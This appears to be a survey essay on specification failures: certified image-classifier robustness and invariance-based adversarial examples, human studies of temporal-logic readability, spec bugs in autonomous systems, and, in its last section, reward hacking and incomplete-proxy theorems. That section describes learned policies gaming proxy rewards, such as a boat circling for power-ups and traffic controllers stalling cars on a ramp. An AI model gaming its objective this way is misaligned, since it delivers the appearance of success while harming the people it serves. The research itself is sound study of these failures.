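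Closed-loop verification has its own annual competition, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present the latest results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. *Closing the Loop* (2026) evaluates verification tools on nine problems from the 2025 competition. One problem requires a car to keep a safe distance when the vehicle in front brakes abruptly. This requirement is much closer to what a designer wants than a property of a single calculation. But the problem fixes how the vehicle in front behaves, and the evaluation replaces continuous motion with a series of short steps.

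## Image classifiers: robustness certified in the wrong distance

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a label, such as the digit someone has written. Many accurate classifiers return a different label after a change too small for people to see. In a well-known example, adding faint noise to a photo of a panda changes the label from "panda" to "gibbon". Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples.

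For a classifier f, an image x and a radius r, the usual specification requires that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. This is the local robustness that Katz and colleagues tested on the aircraft networks. The images within r of x form a ball whose shape depends on the distance measure. Three measures are common, and the last column applies each to a change of 0.3 in one pixel and 0.4 in another, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

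| Distance | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | the number of pixels that change | 2 |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest change in any pixel | 0.4 |

Designers want the label to change exactly when what a person sees changes. Requiring the label to stay the same within a small ball around an image only approximates this. Tilting a digit by a few degrees can move the image far outside the ball, although people still read the same digit. Changing 20 well-chosen pixels can turn a 3 into a 5.

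### How a certificate proves a radius

A ball contains too many images to test, so certification methods calculate how much a classifier's scores can change within it. The classifier gives each label a score and returns the label with the highest one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the scores can change per unit of change in the image. For the ℓ2 distance, the certified radius is the difference between the two highest scores divided by √2 × L. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. If L is 1 and the scores are 3.1 and 2.4, the label cannot change within a radius of about 0.49.

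For the ℓ∞ distance, one can instead pass intervals through the network. Suppose two pixels, a and b, have values 0.5 and 0.4, and r is 0.4. Then a can range from 0.1 to 0.9, and b from 0 to 0.8. A unit that computes 2a − b returns a value between −0.6 and 1.8, and this interval becomes an input to the next layer. The specification holds if the lowest possible score for the predicted label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label.

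A third method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, the certified ℓ2 radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

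All three methods show that a prediction is, in the words of Brau and colleagues, "*stable*, not that it is *correct*". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier returns the right label and has a certificate at the chosen radius. They check the label only at the centre of each ball and assume it is right throughout.

### Changing the digit but not the label

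That assumption fails if the ball contains an image that people would label differently. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an image altered so that its correct label changes but the classifier's answer does not.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such examples inside the balls where classifiers were supposed to be robust. The same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, because it was then the only image task on which classifiers had become strongly robust.

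Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changing each pixel by up to almost 0.5 rarely affects the classifier's output. But someone could add grey strokes of brightness 0.49 that turn a 1 into a 4. The rounding erases the strokes, so the classifier still returns 1, which is now wrong.

For their experiments, the researchers wrote a program that does not need access to any classifier:

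1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and all the training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images slightly, and find the one closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. For the ℓ0 distance, divide the pixels that differ into clusters and change only the clusters needed to make the 8 look like a 3. This took about 26 pixels on average.
4. For the ℓ∞ distance, move every pixel of the test image towards a chosen image of another digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

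The program altered 100 test images for each distance, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a digit other than the original. For every unaltered image, more than 90% of people agreed on the digit.

| Change allowed | Made by | Success rate |
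|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues report that, out of 100 images, the answer changed for 55, stayed the same for 34 and produced no agreement for 18, which adds up to 107. The figure of 55 is probably too high for the 70% rule. The 2019 text gives 48 instead, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for the program's changes of up to 0.3. The higher figures may include images for which the most common answer changed but fell short of 70%.

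The most important test used a classifier that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. The classifier returned the original label for 96 of the program's 100 images at that radius, but it agreed with people on only 63 of the 100. On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. These rates match the shares of alterations that failed to change what people saw, 63% and 12%, because the classifier kept its old answer almost regardless of what people saw, as its certificates guaranteed.

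Other robust classifiers had similar trouble. Of the published defences compared, the one that best resisted ordinary attacks of size 0.4 agreed with people on 8% of the program's successful images at that size, while a network with no defence agreed with them on 51%. However, this gap depends on which undefended network is used. The undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on none of the successful images at size 0.3, so it did no better than the defended ones.

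Tramèr and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by training several networks of the same design to resist changes of different sizes, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the changes a network was trained to resist, the less often its labels for the altered images matched people's labels.

### Why a larger radius must cause errors

Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image that people read as a different digit. If r is larger than ε*(x), that image lies inside the ball, and the specification requires the classifier to give it the same label as x. A classifier that labels x correctly and satisfies the specification must therefore mislabel that image.

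Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the two closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in the ℓ∞ distance. Suppose one is a 4 and the other a 9, and the specification requires every image within 0.4 of the first to be labelled 4 and every image within 0.4 of the second to be labelled 9. The pixel-by-pixel average of the two is 0.3685 from each, so it would need both labels, and no classifier can meet the specification.

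With a radius of 0.3, the balls no longer meet, because 0.6 is less than 0.737. Even so, handmade changes of up to 0.3 altered what people read in 26% of cases. The distance from x to the nearest differently labelled image in a collection is only an upper limit on ε*(x), because people can read many images outside the collection.

This also helps explain how a classifier can be too robust and still do well on the test set. MNIST digits are centred and clean, so few resemble the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, though it would be a poor one in handwriting generally. Changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect this count, so a classifier that relies on such clues can receive large certificates.

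A larger certified margin can mean that a classifier behaves less as its designer intended, whereas in the earlier cases a large margin was at worst uninformative. Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image that people would clearly label differently. If a classifier labels x correctly, a certified radius above ε*(x) proves that it mislabels some image people can read. This specification also fails differently from one that omits a property, because raising the required radius r makes it stricter, and once r exceeds ε*(x), it excludes every classifier that agrees with people.

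Reducing r to ε*(x) removes this conflict but still allows other errors, because the specification then places no requirement on the many images that people read as the same digit but that lie further than ε*(x) from x. Avoiding both problems would require a distance in which any two images of the same digit are closer together than any two images of different digits.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the original task. Given the distance, one could keep a single example of each digit and label every new image correctly by its nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides such a distance, which is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

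### The case for smaller radii

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends robustness within the ball as a minimal requirement. A classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise is unsafe for security-critical work, whatever else it does well. At the radii researchers commonly use, the balls around differently labelled images are far from touching. Yang and colleagues give typical radii of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs whose closest differently labelled training images are 0.212 apart.

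Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack that stays within r. Their theorem assumes that differently labelled images are at least 2r apart and that the correct label never changes within r of an image. They say the first assumption makes the second feasible, but it does not guarantee that the second holds. The MNIST training images satisfy the first assumption at a radius of 0.3, but the human study shows that the correct label can change within that radius.

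The second assumption can also fail at commonly used radii. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used people and GPT-4 to examine attacked CIFAR-10 images. The best classifier mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 such images. The paper classes 727 of these as invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or added something that looked like another one. These invalid images are about 7% of the total, so a perfect score on this benchmark would require some answers that people would reject.

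No single radius works well for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier should keep its label under the noise but change it for the pineapple. However, any ℓ2 ball centered on the original photograph contains either both altered images or neither.

### Rotations, natural variation and perceptual distances

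A more direct approach is to certify robustness to changes that people can name. For rotation, the specification might require the same label at every angle from −10 to 10 degrees, so an interval of angles replaces the ball. Researchers have done the same for other transformations. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define the changes, and some earlier methods use the internal representations of image generators.

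Such a certificate covers only the transformations someone has defined it for, and that list may again be incomplete. Each transformation also needs a limit, because a large enough change can alter the correct label, as when rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, try to learn the relevant changes from data. Their method finds the 500 training images closest to x, calculates the directions in which they vary most, and adds noise mainly in those directions. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where the neighbouring images differ more.

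In one experiment, a network classified whether celebrities were smiling. With σ = 0.5, the new method achieved 92% certified accuracy on 100 test images, and ordinary smoothing achieved 45%. The comparison is biased towards the new method because the same σ gives the two methods different amounts of noise. Ordinary smoothing adds noise to every pixel independently, whereas the new method scales the noise to the variation among neighbours. The network also had no extra training to cope with noise.

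The ellipsoid extends only in the 500 or fewer directions that the method keeps. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, so an attacker can leave the ellipsoid with a tiny change in any other direction. The method as described also chooses neighbours without considering their labels. If some neighbours of a smiling face are not smiling, the ellipsoid may extend towards faces that should have the other label, and a large certificate would repeat the MNIST error. Certified accuracy would not show this error because it uses only the label of the original image.

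A third reply keeps the ball but measures distance in a way closer to human perception. One such measure, LPIPS, compares the internal features that a neural network computes from two images. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) certifies classifiers in this distance. Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker could fool the network that measures similarity as well as the classifier.

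*LipSim* (2023) partly answers them with a perceptual distance that provably changes by no more than the ℓ2 size of a change to the image. This bound makes the distance stable but does not show that it agrees with human judgment. The argument of Tramèr and colleagues implies that a distance that always agreed with people about digits would already amount to a perfect digit classifier.

### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

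Certification has since moved well beyond MNIST. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained certifiable networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier certifiable networks of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they improved certified accuracy by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Transformers, the design behind most large AI models, remain harder to certify. Brau and colleagues know of none with certified radii comparable to those of older convolutional networks.

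A radius of 1 is small for a photograph. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and raising each by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.52, which is outside the ball. The certified radii for photographs are therefore far smaller than the distance at which Tramèr and colleagues turned a bird into a pineapple, and they exclude many changes that nobody could see.

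The software that issues certificates can also be faulty. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports soundness problems in the design and code of earlier certifiers, which could therefore certify a prediction that was not robust. It presents a certifier with a machine-checked proof, which removes this kind of error but does not change the specification.

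Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted label, though papers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the image, the prediction may be wrong and still be certified, so a certificate does not show whether an attack has taken place.

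Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, by showing where adversarial examples cannot be. They also warn of "security theater", because a user who trusts the word "guaranteed" may neglect other protections. This concern is plausible, but they give no example of a user who did so. They acknowledge the objection that partial protection is better than none, but answer that the way researchers present certificates makes false confidence likely.

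Mangal and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having the system refuse to answer whenever an input has no certificate at radius r. If the system does answer, an attacker who moved the image by no more than r cannot have changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee for attackers who stay within that distance, so the dispute is largely about whether real attackers would.

Researchers have made patches that cause the vision systems of autonomous vehicles to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A patch can change the pixels it covers by far more than any certified radius, but a human driver still sees a stop sign.

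## A capture-the-flag experiment: whether people can see what a specification misses

People can tell at a glance which digit an image shows. Reading a formal specification is much harder, but a person has to do it, because only people know what they intended. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran their own test.

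### The task

They asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic that restricted where the blue players could be and when. There were three possible answers:

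- valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it
- invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose

The winning runs are the intended behaviours here, so the third answer means that the specification has a gap.

The following example is invented, and uses the simpler rules of a 2024 follow-up. A robot starts at square (1, 1) and moves one square per step. It wins if it reaches (8, 8) within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player at (5, 5). The specification has two parts:

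- Eventually, from time 0 to time 30, X = 8 and Y = 8.
- Always, from time 0 to time 20, X < 4 or X > 6 or Y < 4 or Y > 6.

The second part keeps the robot out of the nine squares on and around the red player. Many plans satisfy both parts and win, such as walking along the bottom edge and up the side, which takes 14 steps. But the second part stops applying at time 20. The robot could walk to (3, 5), pace back and forth until time 20, and step to (4, 5), where the red player catches it. The path still satisfies the specification if it continues to (8, 8), arriving at time 28. The right answer is "invalid", because blue can satisfy the specification and still lose.

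### Accuracy and confidence

Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants judged a specification valid even though blue could lose. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong when blue could lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which would lead to the wrong answer in the example above.

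Each participant saw some cases as the formula itself, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, although people preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, but all the formulas were fairly short.

Familiarity with formal methods helped scores only a little (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field best were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Education was significant in the overall statistical model, but its correlation with the score was not significant on its own.

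Participants had only a few practice questions to learn the task, and a wrong answer cost them only 67 cents. Engineers checking a real system would have more experience with it and more at stake, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often they would be right. But the game was easier than checking a real system in one respect, because its rules stated exactly what counted as winning.

### Misreading temporal logic

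Some mistakes come from the logic itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, which is related to signal temporal logic but uses true-or-false conditions, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Three groups of students (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers took part in the surveys, and all of them had encountered the logic before. They translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and in the later rounds they also judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. Participants made the most errors when translating English into formulas, which is what people do when they write a specification. The researchers made errors similar to the students'.

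Siu and colleagues reanalysed some of the data and reported that common errors included misunderstanding "eventually" and "until", and overlooking an "always" or adding one by accident. Suppose the designer of the locomotive in the last survey wants the engine to be off whenever the door is open, but writes "if the door is open, the engine is off", without an "always". In linear temporal logic, a formula with no temporal operator describes only the first moment of a run.

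| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | closed | closed | open | open |
| Engine | off | on | on | on |

This run satisfies the formula because the door is closed at moment 1. Without "always" in front, the formula applies only to that moment, so every run that starts with the door closed satisfies it, whatever happens later, and any margin would depend on the first moment alone. Adding "always" would make the formula fail on this run at moment 3. If every run of the system starts with the door closed, the vacuity checks used on circuits would catch the mistake.

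### Asking people for example runs

One proposed remedy is to have people look at concrete runs as well as the formula. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested a version of this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024). Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw runs that satisfied the specification before they answered. They needed three runs in which blue won to answer "valid", or one in which blue lost to answer "invalid".

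| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the specification only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Also drew runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Also drew runs, which software checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but each had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing. The overall accuracy of 65% is not comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three. The earlier tendency to do worse on invalid specifications was not significant this time.

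Three winning runs can't prove that a specification is valid, because a single losing run among the rest would make it invalid. When the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They could apply the specification correctly and still miss a losing run. One participant took a better approach and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught.

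Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for such cases and show people a varied set of runs that barely satisfy the specification. This should help designers notice a wrong threshold, because a car following at 2.1 m would immediately look wrong to someone who meant 5 m. But the car that halts far back in a moving lane satisfies the specification by a large margin, so a search for small margins would not find it.

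People may also fail to learn from an example of what their specification gets wrong. In *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Chechik, Kang and colleagues summarise a large study of students learning the specification language Alloy. When a student's specification was wrong, the software could show a run that exposed the error, or give another kind of hint. None of the hints improved retention, and only those that pointed to the exact location of the error improved immediate performance.

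### Accepting or rejecting one example at a time

TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop, requires much less work from the user. The user makes a request in plain English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and some tests. TiCoder picks tests that some candidates pass and others fail, and the user accepts each test, rejects it, or marks it as undefined. TiCoder then discards candidates that conflict with the user's answers.

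For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder might first ask whether [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3]. The user says yes. It then asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, so the result should not contain repeats. The request didn't specify this, and the user may not have thought about it.

In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but I think the improvement is plausible because the tool finds the revealing case and the person only has to judge one output. In the capture-the-flag experiments, people had to find that case themselves.

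TiCoder's questions cover only differences between its candidates, so they miss any wrong assumption that all the candidates share. Lahiri also notes that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. In its example, a user wants a robot to follow every pickup with a delivery before making another pickup. The software keeps every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the user's answers so far. It compares its current best formula with another, finds a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user about that run.

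At one point, the best formula required only that a delivery follow each pickup at some later time. A rival formula also forbade a second pickup before the delivery. The software showed the user the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", the user rejected it, and the rival became the best formula. The software reached the intended formula after 16 labelled runs with one hint in plain English, and after 20 without it.

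When the software compared its formula with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the intended one for all 36 targets. It needed fewer than seven questions on average beyond the initial ten labelled runs, even though some searches covered about five million formulas.

A less thorough version, which compared only three rivals at a time, shows why the choice of runs matters. In simulated settings such as a taxi and an office, it ended with a wrong formula 135 times. When Roy and Huang tested these formulas on random runs, 60 runs exposed only 3 of the 135 errors, and 300 runs exposed 21. A person watching random simulations would be just as unlikely to see the errors.

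The guarantee holds only if the intended formula is among those searched, and all of those formulas use events that somebody chose at the start. If the events are "pickup" and "deliver", two runs that differ only in which room receives the parcel look identical, so no question can reveal that the robot delivers to the wrong room. The method can correct how a specification relates the quantities it mentions, but it cannot add a missing one, and missing quantities cause the most serious gaps. The "user" in these experiments was a program that always labelled runs correctly, and Roy and Huang leave a study with people to future work.

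### Alternative readings from a language model

A language model can also propose several readings of a requirement for a person to choose from. Chechik and colleagues report that participants in the Dagstuhl seminar thought models were well suited to this. The participants recommended using several models, because a single model that writes both the specification and the code may make the same mistake in both. They rejected using language models for the verification itself.

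This could help with an ambiguous request such as "remove duplicates", though the choice still depends on the person making it. One working group thought that models could point out failure scenarios that experts had overlooked, but that non-experts should not rely on models to describe a field, because non-experts cannot judge the answers. These are opinions from a seminar, not experimental results, though a model trained on accounts of many past accidents could well point out a failure that a design team had missed.

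This kind of checking takes a lot of work. Pamela Zave told the seminar that 62% of the code in a formal model of network architecture was there only to validate the model.

### Failures that nobody thought of

A person who rejects an example or picks a reading is answering a question that has already come up. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) is about the questions that nobody raises. Hollander defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want", and argues that such bugs are obvious once found but impossible to list in advance. Hollander has a commercial interest in convincing people that they need more testing, as the founder and chief technology officer of Foretellix, which sells tools for testing automated vehicles.

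In one of Hollander's examples, a delivery robot standing still blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. Probably nobody had considered that a robot could be unsafe while doing nothing. The robot would have satisfied a speed limit by the largest possible margin. Showing people example runs might not have helped either, since a robot waiting at the kerb looks harmless unless the example includes someone who needs to get past.

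In another case, a military targeting device reset its coordinates after a battery change, and soldiers called a fatal air strike on themselves. The reset might have seemed reasonable to anyone who didn't consider how the device would be used in battle.

Hollander's main remedy is to simulate huge numbers of scenarios that randomly combine factors such as road layout, weather, equipment faults and other drivers' behaviour. Engineers have to list these factors but not the failures they might produce together. Ten options in each of six categories already give a million combinations. Hollander cites a collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine that was running a red light on the wrong side of the road. An engineer could easily list each of those circumstances without thinking of them together.

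When a simulation or an accident reveals a bug in a specification, engineers can also look for related ones. The delivery robot case, for example, might lead them to ask how stationary vehicles would affect people fleeing a tsunami.

This is a sensible way to search for unexpected combinations, but Hollander gives no figures on how many spec bugs it finds before they cause harm. The software also has to detect failures. The delivery robot hit nobody, so a collision check would have passed it. To catch the problem, the simulation would have needed a wheelchair user, a blocked route onto the sidewalk and a check that pedestrians can get where they are going.

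## Reward functions that leave out part of what matters

Hollander's delivery robot blocked a wheelchair by accident, since nothing in its design rewarded it for standing in the way. A reinforcement learning program, by contrast, searches for whatever scores well. It tries out behaviours, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase its reward. That reward is usually a proxy for what the designer values, so the program can score well without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

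Suppose one behaviour in a million exploits a mistake in the reward and scores higher than every behaviour that doesn't. A system that picks a behaviour at random will almost never pick an exploit, but a search that tries ten million behaviours and keeps the highest-scoring one will select an exploit more than 99.99% of the time. Likewise, a search for the shortest program that satisfies the weak ladder contract would soon find the line that returns 0.

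One can turn a reward into a specification by requiring the reward to be at least some number c. A run's margin is the amount by which its reward exceeds c, and training selects the runs with the largest margins. If those runs meet the specification without doing what the designer intends, training leads to unintended behaviour. In the racing game, the boat that goes in circles has a larger margin than one that finishes the race.

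### The incomplete-proxy theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a robot whose proxy leaves out some of what its designer values. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the designer values. For a system that recommends videos, these might include ad revenue, diversity and community well-being.
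- True value is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A constraint limits which states are possible. It is continuous and tightens as any attribute rises, so all the attributes draw on one limited resource.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L.
- The robot moves through possible states and pushes the proxy towards its highest attainable level, or ever higher if there is no such level.

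If the state converges, every attribute the proxy omits must end at its minimum value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy's value. This may be harmless if the minimum values are acceptable.

The main theorem says when it is harmful. Ignore the floors for a moment, and suppose that for every level u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Then for any u and any incomplete proxy, optimisation eventually takes true value below u, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. The proof takes four steps:

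1. Consider the possible states worth at least u. If there are none, value is already below u. If there are some, compactness means that the proxy has a highest score among them, P, at some state s.
2. Starting from s, lower an unmentioned attribute slightly, which a low enough floor permits. This frees some of the resource, so a mentioned attribute can rise.
3. The proxy ignores the lowered attribute, so the new state scores more than P. The highest attainable score is therefore also above P.
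4. The robot pushes the proxy towards that highest score. Whenever its score is above P, the state must be worth less than u.

The argument works for any search method and any choice of attributes to leave out. Compactness is also necessary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this by constructing a non-compact case in which the robot can maximise an incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to at least u.

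### Nine units shared among three attributes

Suppose three attributes share 9 units of a resource, and true value is the sum of the square roots of their shares. The best split gives each attribute 3 units, for a true value of 5.20. The proxy includes only the first two attributes, so the robot moves units from the third attribute to those two. The table also gives results for natural logarithms in place of square roots.

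| Units left for the third attribute | Proxy (roots) | True value (roots) | Proxy (logarithms) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 4.22 | 4.54 | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 4.24 | 4.27 | 3.01 | −3.90 |
| 0.000001 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 3.01 | −10.81 |

With square roots, the loss stops at 4.24, because the third share cannot fall below zero and a share of zero does only limited harm. With logarithms, the loss has no limit, and most of it comes when the proxy has almost stopped improving. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains about 0.0002 while true value falls by 6.9.

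The early results can also look good. If the shares start at 1, 1 and 7, the true value, measured as the sum of their square roots, is 4.65. It rises to 5.20 as the robot evens out the shares, then falls to 4.24.

Changing the example shows which assumptions matter:

- **Diminishing returns.** If value is simply the total number of units, moving them around costs nothing. The theorem doesn't apply, because one attribute can rise without limit while another falls by the same amount, so the set of good states is unbounded.
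- **A shared resource.** If the third attribute has 3 units of its own that the robot can't spend elsewhere, leaving it out of the proxy does no harm.
- **A low floor.** If a rule reserves 1 unit for the third attribute, true value stops at 5.00 with square roots and at 2.77 with logarithms.

The loss is bounded in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own numerical example. Value is the sum of four attributes, whose squares may add up to at most 100. Optimizing a proxy that includes only two of them sets each of those to about 7.07 and the others to zero, for a value of 14.1, compared with 20 in the best state. The loss grows no larger because pushing an attribute below zero increases its square, which uses up more of the limit of 100 instead of freeing some for the other attributes.

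### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested how the effects of such mistakes change as systems become more capable. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each faulty reward and measured the true reward separately.

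| Mistake | Example | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a ramp, and the proxy reward was average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped those cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but average commuting time rose sharply because cars were stuck on the ramp. The results for smaller networks showed no sign of this change.

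In most of the nine cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a high correlation did not rule out a later failure. Greater capability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible also produced high game scores, because better pilots survived longer and passed more checkpoints. Wrong weights did less damage than wrong concepts, which fits the earlier contrast between a wrong threshold and a missing quantity, but nine handmade cases are too few to show that this holds generally.

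### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a designer who uses an incomplete reward as a proxy for the true one can raise the expected proxy reward without ever lowering the expected true reward.

Unhackability is a very strong requirement. A theorem establishes this for environments with finitely many states and actions, and for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which means that for some policy, the set includes every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Under these conditions, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

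A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. Within an open set of policies, a policy can be changed slightly in any direction in that space. Unless the proxy and the intended reward define the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other. The same is true among policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy, because these also contain an open set.

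Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The rooms are equally valuable, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, the proxy is unhackable because the kitchen alone can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms. If the robot can choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen always scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

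For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result by requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line. If they do, any two rewards that are not constant across the policies rank them either identically or in exactly opposite orders. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the proxy is useful, or that a designer who cannot write down the true reward could find it.

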